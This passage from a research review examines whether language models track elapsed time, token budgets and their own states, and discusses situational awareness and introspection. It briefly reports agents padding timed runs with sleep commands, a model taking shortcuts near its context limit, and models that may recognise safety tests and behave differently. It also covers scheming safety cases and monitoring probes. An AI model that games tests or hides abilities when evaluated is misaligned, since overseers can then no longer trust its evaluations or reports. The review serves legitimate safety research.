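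These results don't contradict *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*. To compare two printed texts, a model only needs the rule that longer texts take longer. To estimate its own time, it must know or predict the number of tokens, multiply by its speed and add any waiting. The models seem to have learned the rule, but Garikaparthi's results are evidence against the stronger claim that they use it to track their own time. Neither study examined internal states, so the models could contain a better estimate that doesn't affect their answers, as sometimes happens when they count lists.

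### Late-2026 agents with access to a clock

*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested newer models in the software that normally runs them as agents, with Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, and GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in Codex. All three could check a clock. Each agent attempted each of the benchmark's 222 tasks at three requested durations and was told to work for the full period. The requests ranged from one minute to 60 hours.

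| Agent | Runs within 5% of the requested time | Typical error factor | Increase in working time for a 16-fold longer request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 4% | 2.86 | 1.9-fold |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 1.77 | 5.0-fold |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 1.18 | 12.1-fold |

Fable tended to run over on short requests and stop early on long ones. This looks like Vierordt's law, people's tendency to overestimate short durations and underestimate long ones. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko give a simpler explanation, that Fable mostly works for as long as the task needs, regardless of the length requested. The difference between Fable and Astra remained when the researchers ran each in the other's software.

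A count of tokens may do little to help a model keep time, as one of Fable's runs shows. Fable was asked to spend 75 seconds on a chemistry question. It reasoned for ten minutes before it first checked the clock, supposedly to pace itself, and answered after 15 minutes. At its typical speed of about 80 tokens per second, it would have produced about 48,000 tokens by that first check, so even a very rough conversion from tokens to seconds would have shown that the time was up.

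Astra sometimes spent part of an on-time run waiting instead of working. The researchers read the transcripts of 49 of its on-time runs on agent tasks. In 14, Astra appeared to finish and then ran a sleep command, which lets time pass while adding almost no tokens. In another 24, it rechecked earlier work, which may or may not have been useful.

The agents also had to forecast how long each task would take them when no duration was requested. Sol and Astra were much less accurate at this than at following a requested duration, while Fable's typical error was slightly smaller. Typical errors were a factor of 2.6 for Fable, 2.9 for Astra and 3.8 for Sol, and most forecasts were too high. All three agents gave a median forecast of 15 minutes, but their median times were 13, 10 and 6 minutes. People usually underestimate how long their own tasks will take, which psychologists call the planning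 fallacy. The agents' errors were smaller than GPT-5's in Garikaparthi's experiment, but their tasks were also longer, and a guess based on how long people take is less wrong when the agent's work also takes minutes.

Recall was much better when the session record showed timestamps and tool durations. Sol's estimates were then typically off by a factor of only 1.07. After the researchers removed these cues, the factor rose to 5.4 for Sol and about 2.6 for the other two models. However, they also removed the models' hidden reasoning, and with it many of the tokens that had taken time to generate. Most of Sol's and Astra's errors came from a set of science questions. On the remaining tasks, the factors were between 1.4 and 2.0, so a visible record of the work can support a rough estimate even without a clock.

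### Time that passes between turns

An animal's timing signals keep changing while it waits. In the rats on the treadmill, for example, time cells fired one after another throughout the delay. The rats were running, but no new event had to mark each second. A language model has no signal that changes between two messages, so its input is the same after a pause of eight months as after one of eight seconds, unless someone adds the time.

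Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, studied how this affects agents that use tools. They wrote and generated 1,864 conversations in 76 settings, from airline baggage rules to stock prices. Each ended with a question that the agent could answer from an earlier tool result or by calling the tool again. They made three versions of each conversation, with different gaps before the last question. The gaps were about three seconds, three minutes and three hours for stock prices, and about three minutes, three days and three months for baggage rules.

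For each version, at least five people judged whether the agent should call the tool again, and the researchers kept the 3,016 cases with a clear preference. A model's score was the average of two rates, how often it called the tool when people wanted a new call and how often it didn't when they preferred no call. A model that always or never called the tool would score 50%.

Without timestamps, the best of 18 models scored just over 55%. This isn't surprising, because the model then receives the same input for all three versions of a conversation. But even with a timestamp on every message, no model scored above 65%. Stating the gap outright, for example as "2 minutes passed", raised a few models' scores by at most four points, so subtracting timestamps wasn't the main difficulty. Most models called tools more often when given timestamps, even in cases where people considered it unnecessary.

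The models also called tools more often in longer conversations, even when the time gaps were similar. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the models treat the number of turns as a sign that information is old. This resembles the token-time hypothesis, but here using length in place of time did not help, and the models agreed with people least often in the longest conversations.

A general reminder to consider elapsed time had almost no effect. Detailed examples of when to check again helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini considerably, but few of the other models. Training was more successful. The researchers trained five small open models on the human judgments from 50 settings, using direct preference optimization, which makes preferred responses more likely relative to rejected ones. All five improved greatly on the other 26 settings, so even small models can learn to use printed times in settings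 they haven't seen before.

*Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found, in tests of five newer models, that an agent can know the date without acting on it. In one test conversation, a user books a medical check-up for May 6 and returns on June 5 to ask how to plan the evening. The agent can check a clock and still has the notes on how to prepare for the check-up, but its records don't show whether the user attended.

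The four models that showed their reasoning checked the clock in 105 of the 112 cases in which the appointment had passed. Yet 42 of the 92 answers that could be scored after a clock check treated the appointment as still to come. In 116 of 346 responses across several versions of the test, the reasoning stated that the date had passed but the answer treated the event as upcoming. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-397B produced 111 of these responses and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash produced none, so not all current models have this problem.

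One explanation Su and colleagues suggest is that a model may connect words such as "tonight" and "tomorrow" in the old notes to the new date. Printing the current date in the user's message reduced the outdated answers from 71 to 28 in 118 matched cases. When the prompt also gave the appointment date and stated that it had passed, outdated answers fell from 73 to zero in 123 cases. But 102 of 189 answers under this condition contained words associated with a completed appointment, some of them hedged, although the agent had no evidence that the user had gone.

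### A clock signal outside the text

*ChronoState* (August 2026) tested whether a model can use elapsed time that doesn't appear in the text. The researchers kept the original weights of Qwen2.5-3B fixed and trained small added parts that make up 0.3% of the total weights. Software supplies the elapsed seconds τ and converts them into 31 numbers. Thirty come from waves of different frequencies, and the last is ln(1 + τ). The researchers chose the logarithm, so it isn't evidence that models compress time on their own.

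From these 31 numbers, the added parts compute two vectors, γ and β, at each of 35 places in the network. They then change the internal state h to

h′ = h + α ⊙ (γ ⊙ h + β)

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and the learned vector α sets how strongly the time signal affects each entry.

The prompt describes a situation, and the model chooses one of four actions. For example, if saved data remain valid for ten minutes, the model should reuse them when τ is 300 seconds and refresh them when τ is 1,800 seconds.

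| Model and time signal | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Trained with hidden time, correct time | 93.1% |
| Trained with hidden time, time set to zero | 55.1% |
| Trained with hidden time, time taken from another example | 33.2% |
| Trained with printed timestamps | 98.9% |
| Original model, printed timestamp | 37.4% |
| Original model, no time | 37.3% |

After training, printed timestamps worked better than the hidden signal, but the original model did no better with a timestamp than without one. The advantage of the hidden signal is that nothing a user writes can change it, and it can't get lost in a long conversation. Researchers can also change the time while keeping every token the same, to test whether the time affects the answer.

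The model followed the hidden time signal even when that signal was wrong, so a faulty clock would mislead it. When the signal carried a time from another example, the model chose the action that fitted the false time in about 90% of the cases where that action was available and differed from the correct one. When a printed time contradicted the hidden one, it followed the hidden one in 91% of cases.

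The learned rules also didn't transfer to every situation. Accuracy was 84% for durations that did not appear in training, but only 51% on problems that involved nothing but waiting for a usage quota to reset. In training, the model had seen quota resets only in combination with other rules. The researchers don't claim that the model tracks time by itself, since an external clock does the measuring.

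## Whether tracking a quantity amounts to awareness of it

Researchers who study awareness in language models usually define it as a testable ability to have information about oneself and one's circumstances and act on it. Their tests don't address whether a model experiences anything. Even in this testable sense, a model can track a quantity without being aware of it.

### What situational awareness means

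*Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) sets three conditions for situational awareness. The model must know in technical detail how developers build and test models like it, be able to recognise whether it is in training, testing or deployment, and know that these facts apply to itself. In the paper's example of the last condition, the actor Brad Pitt loses his memory and reads in a newspaper that Brad Pitt needs daily medication. He won't look for any until he suspects that he is Pitt. Likewise, a model could know that a certain Claude model has a context window of 200,000 tokens without knowing that it is that model.

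Berglund and colleagues also tested whether facts learned in training can guide behaviour when the prompt doesn't mention them. They fine-tuned models on descriptions of invented chatbots, for example that the company Latent AI makes Pangolin and that Pangolin answers in German. Then they asked how Latent AI's chatbot would reply to a question about the weather. The models failed when the training data repeated the same descriptions, but partly succeeded when the data included hundreds of paraphrases. Learning of this kind may be one reason models assume token limits that nobody has mentioned, as some did in the Tower of Hanoi experiments.

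*Me, Myself, and AI*, which introduced the Situational Awareness Dataset in 2024, defines situational awareness more broadly, as a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances. The dataset's more than 13,000 questions test, for instance, whether a model can recognise its own text, predict its own behaviour and distinguish an internal evaluation from real use. All 16 models tested did better than chance, but even the best, Claude 3 Opus, scored far below the human baseline on some tasks.

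Awareness tests from 2026 still focus on whether a model can tell what stage of development it is in and whether anyone is watching it. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) measures both. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, mostly from 2025, on 15 abilities and compared them with 36 people. The median model outscored people on only one ability, judging whether a text came from training, evaluation or deployment. None of the 15 abilities concerns context length, token budgets or clock time.

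In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed tests of whether a model understands the system it runs in. According to *Evaluating and monitoring for AI scheming*, these include a test of whether a model will, without being told to, change its own configuration to get around a constraint, such as a limit on how many tokens it can output. Such a test shows whether a model can find and change a limit, but not whether it can tell how close it is to reaching the limit.

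*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) also rates the evidence as conflicted, partly because a model that recognises a public benchmark may have memorised it. Scores on the Situational Awareness Dataset correlate moderately with scores on a general knowledge test. The review treats this as a reason to doubt that the dataset measures situational awareness specifically, while *Me, Myself, and AI* stresses that general knowledge only partly predicts the scores.

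### Four steps from an internal code to awareness

The argument that a model is aware of a quantity it tracks has four premises: the quantity can be decoded from the model's internal state, the model uses it in its computation, the model can report it, and the model connects it with its own situation and acts appropriately. Each premise needs separate evidence.

A successful probe establishes the first premise, but Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, show that this implies little. They gave the open model OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, added a vector to its internal state throughout one of them, and trained a probe to identify that sentence from the state at the end of the prompt. Even in a version with random weights, the probe was right 37% of the time, against 11% by chance. That version was untrained, so it can't have learned to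 use this information.

Merzouk and colleagues note that researchers would have to patch or remove the natural activity along the probe's direction to show that a model uses its estimate of remaining output. But a model that uses a quantity may still be unable to describe it. Lindsey (2026) notes in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that models can misdescribe the mechanisms they use for calculations.

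A model's report of a quantity is good evidence only if it changes when the quantity changes, since the model may just be repeating a familiar figure. Rubin and colleagues also asked OLMo which sentence they had altered. After 8.4 billion tokens of training, the probe was right 98.3% of the time, but the model's answers were still at chance. The released base model answered correctly 89.6% of the time, but only 37.7% when the researchers added the vector a few layers later, so a failed report in one setting doesn't prove that a model can't report the information.

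Accurate reports don't guarantee suitable action either. In the medical check-up experiment, agents sometimes stated in their reasoning that the date had passed and then advised the user as if it hadn't. Researchers could test whether a model connects a limit with its own situation by changing what happens at the limit. A model that understands its limit should have less reason to hurry if running out of context only triggers an automatic summary than if running out ends the task.

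If a model acts suitably, that doesn't prove the earlier premises. For example, models trained to solve several maths problems in one answer learned to write briefly, which suits a tight limit, but nobody has shown that they represent a limit internally.

| Quantity | Decodable | Used | Reported | Connected with the model's situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of a written number | Yes, both rough size and digits | Partly: moving a digit's code changes some answers | Yes, by copying it | Only if the text presents it as the model's own limit |
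| Elapsed context | Yes, in short outputs | Partly: scaling units that track it changes summary length | Poorly: estimates cluster at a few values | No clear test without a printed count |
| Characters in a line | Yes, to within about five | Yes: changing the count changes the line break | Barely tested | Suitable action, but only shown for line breaks |
| Items in a list | Yes, for short lists | Yes, in some models | Exactly, up to a limit | Does not concern the model itself |
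| Remaining output | Yes, roughly | Unknown | As a rough fraction, after training | Unknown |
| Token budget | No published probe of the remainder | Unknown | Sometimes wrongly, even with printed figures | Mixed: some models stop early with room left |
| Clock time | Not computable from tokens alone | Yes, in a small model trained with an external clock | Roughly, if timestamps are visible | Varies widely among agents with a clock |

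No quantity has strong evidence in every column. Researchers have traced the character count in detail, but it matters only for formatting text. Budgets and clock time matter more for a model's situation, but almost all the evidence about them comes from the model's behaviour, often when the figures were printed in its input.

### A thermostat, a page edge and a printed countdown

A thermostat with a dial seems to meet all four conditions. An observer can read the temperature from the bend of its metal strip, the strip switches the heating, the dial shows the temperature, and the heating comes on when the room is cold. Few people would call the device aware, partly because its response is fixed. It heats a cold house whether or not anyone is home.

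In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) describe a similar rule for language models. The rule would print "my activations were altered" whenever the size of an internal state exceeded a threshold. It could detect alterations reliably without representing them as alterations, so suitable behaviour in one familiar task is weak evidence of awareness. The evidence is stronger if the same quantity guides different decisions, such as shortening an answer, skipping a search or warning the user, especially in situations that training didn't cover.

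A person writing by hand can end a sentence before the edge of the page without counting letters. They may be far off if asked how many more letters would have fitted, yet they know the page is nearly full. Requiring a model to report an exact number would therefore be too strict, and a fairer test is to ask whether the next paragraph or file will fit. The comparison doesn't show that Claude 3.5 Haiku is aware of the lines it breaks, though, because the writer can also use what they know about the page to write smaller, fetch another sheet or explain why they stopped.

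A model that repeats "165,000 tokens left" from its input gives an accurate report without tracking anything. It may still be aware of its budget, as a driver who reads the gauge is aware of the fuel level. A better test is whether the reported figure falls as the model writes between updates, and whether the model then turns down a job that needs 200,000 tokens but accepts one that needs 50,000. A model that passes both parts has kept track of its own output and applied the figure to its own work. Copying a printed number isn't introspection, but the number can support situational awareness when the model uses it this way.

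### Can models report their own internal states?

Introspection requires access to something an observer couldn't work out from the text alone. Singh and colleagues summarise an experiment by Binder and colleagues (2024), in which a model fine-tuned to predict its own behaviour did so better than another model with the same information. This suggests the model had some special access to itself, but it may only have simulated how it would respond, without representing its internal states as such.

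Lindsey's definition is stricter. A report must be accurate, depend causally on the state it describes, and not be based on the model's own written output. The model must also register the state internally before describing it. A model that estimates the length of its answer by rereading it doesn't meet this definition, even if the estimate is accurate.

To test for introspection, Lindsey added vectors for concepts such as "bread" to the internal states of Claude models. Lindsey told the models that researchers might inject a thought, but not whether they had or what it was about. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested introspection.

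Zero false alarms in 100 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. If a real disturbance occurred in one of every 1,000 conversations, a 20% detection rate would produce 0.2 correct reports per 1,000, while a 3% false-alarm rate would produce about 30 false ones. Such reports could therefore be useless for finding rare events, even if some are genuine.

It is also unclear what the models detect. When Singh and colleagues added trials in which the prompt alone pushed the model towards a concept, four open models often mistook these for injections. The models may therefore detect that something is unusual rather than that someone has changed their internal state. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) found that models could notice an injection without reliably identifying the concept, and that they often guessed common words such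 as "apple".

Singh and colleagues argue that a report can depend on a model's internal state without being introspective. A model that judges the mood of a text reads the answer from its internal states, but nobody calls this introspection. The same applies to counting. When Dai and Fan transplanted a count, some models' answers followed it even though the list hadn't changed. Those answers depended on internal states, but the models were reporting the length of a list, not a fact about themselves.

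*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) argues that accurate behaviour often can't establish introspection without evidence about mechanisms. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) provides some of that evidence. It found features in Gemma 3 27B that respond to injected vectors and suppress other features that promote the answer "no". Removing the direction associated with refusing requests raised the model's detection of injections from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. The model's usual failure to report injections therefore seems to come partly from a trained habit of denying internal states.

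Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, altered one of ten tokens and had models identify which one. Three models had average accuracies between 44% and 66%, compared with 10% for random guessing. One group of attention heads affected whether a model reported a change, and one or two heads in a later layer helped select the position.

As with miscounted lists, a model can hold information internally that doesn't reach its answer. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found signs of detection inside a Qwen model whose output denied any injection. The signs weakened in the final layers. When the prompt included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, detection rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

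All these experiments use artificial disturbances. Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, instead trained models to report states that occur in normal operation. Some questions concerned routing in mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few. The model had to name the expert that ranked highest for a particular word. Some models had 256 experts to choose from, so guessing would rarely succeed.

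The models learned to answer most types of question, including how uncertain they had been about the next token, but not to report what share of the routing weight the leading expert received. One test used near-ties, in which rounding changed the chosen expert although the text stayed the same. The models' answers named one of the two tied experts but matched the chosen one only at chance. Their answers were better than chance when Geiping changed the routing, except when a completely random expert replaced the leading one.

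A similar method might teach models to report elapsed tokens, since software can supply the correct count at every step. Teaching them to report remaining output would be harder because the correct value is known only once the answer ends. To test whether a report comes from an internal count or from the visible text, researchers would have to change the internal count while keeping the text the same.

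### Benefits and risks of knowing a limit

An accurate estimate of its remaining token budget would help an agent plan. Suppose it has 30,000 tokens left, four files to repair at about 8,000 tokens each, and a final report that needs 3,000. It can't finish everything, but it can repair three files and report that the fourth is unfinished. If its estimate is 40,000, it may run out while repairing the fourth file and never write the report. If its estimate is 15,000, it will repair only one file and leave 19,000 tokens unused. With an accurate estimate, the agent can also reserve enough tokens to finish an action that would be harmful to interrupt, although it may still not report unfinished work honestly.

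The same knowledge could make models harder to test. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) compares the problem to psychology experiments in which people behave differently because they know they are being studied. A model that recognises a safety test might hide an ability or behave better than it would in real use. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites findings by the safety organisation Apollo Research that leading models can reliably distinguish evaluation transcripts from real deployment and sometimes act on the difference.

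A token limit could be one of the clues that a model is being tested. Suppose 90% of tests but 10% of real jobs have a budget of exactly 20,000 tokens. Seeing that budget multiplies the odds of a test by nine. If 1% of all jobs are tests, the probability rises from 1% to about 8%. Other clues could raise it further. Evaluators can remove this clue by giving tests the same range of limits as real jobs. Whether models already use token limits this way is unknown.

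Developers have observed models behaving differently near a limit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, took shortcuts near the apparent end of its context window, which looks more like poor planning than deception. A model might also behave well for most of a task and then act against its instructions near the end, when it expects no further checks, but this is only a conjecture. Both the observed shortcuts and this possibility are reasons to test models near their limits as well as at the start of a task.

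The benefits may be hard to get without the risks. After training, Geiping's models claimed human attributes less often and did slightly better on questions about introspection, but they may also have become more aware of being evaluated. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) notes that situational awareness makes AI products more useful, so developers have a reason to increase it. DeepMind had argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals, because this would require exceptional stealth and at least basic situational awareness. The reviewers found that the cited literature supports treating situational awareness as relevant to safety and a matter of degree, but doesn't establish that "basic" awareness is the right minimum.

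### What probes could add to monitoring

Unlike asking the model, using a probe can reveal an internal state without changing it. *Don't Ask* (2026) found that models' numerical ratings of their own states are unreliable, partly because asking for a rating disturbs the state. Asking a model halfway through an answer how much it has left to write could likewise change the rest of the answer.

Merzouk and colleagues suggest using a remaining-output probe to look for decorative reasoning, meaning text that looks like reasoning but doesn't affect the answer. If a model writes "Wait" and the probe's estimate doesn't rise, the apparent change of mind may not be real. The estimate rose at 95% of the 55 "Wait" tokens, compared with 48% of the comparison tokens, so this check would have flagged only about three cases. They didn't test whether the reasoning in those cases was decorative. The probe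 may also be responding only to the word "Wait".

A monitor could also compare the probe's estimate with what an agent tells its user. If the agent says it is nearly finished but the probe predicts thousands more tokens, a person could check the work. Existing probes haven't been tested for this purpose, and they often fail on tasks they weren't trained on. They also predict when the text will end, not whether the task will be complete, so a probe could give the same low estimate for an agent about to abandon its work as for one that has almost finished it.

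A probe for the remaining token budget would be more useful for detecting whether limits change a model's behaviour. Evaluators would first have to find an internal representation of that budget. They could then give the model the same task with different budgets and check whether any change in honesty or rule-following depends on the budget it represents.
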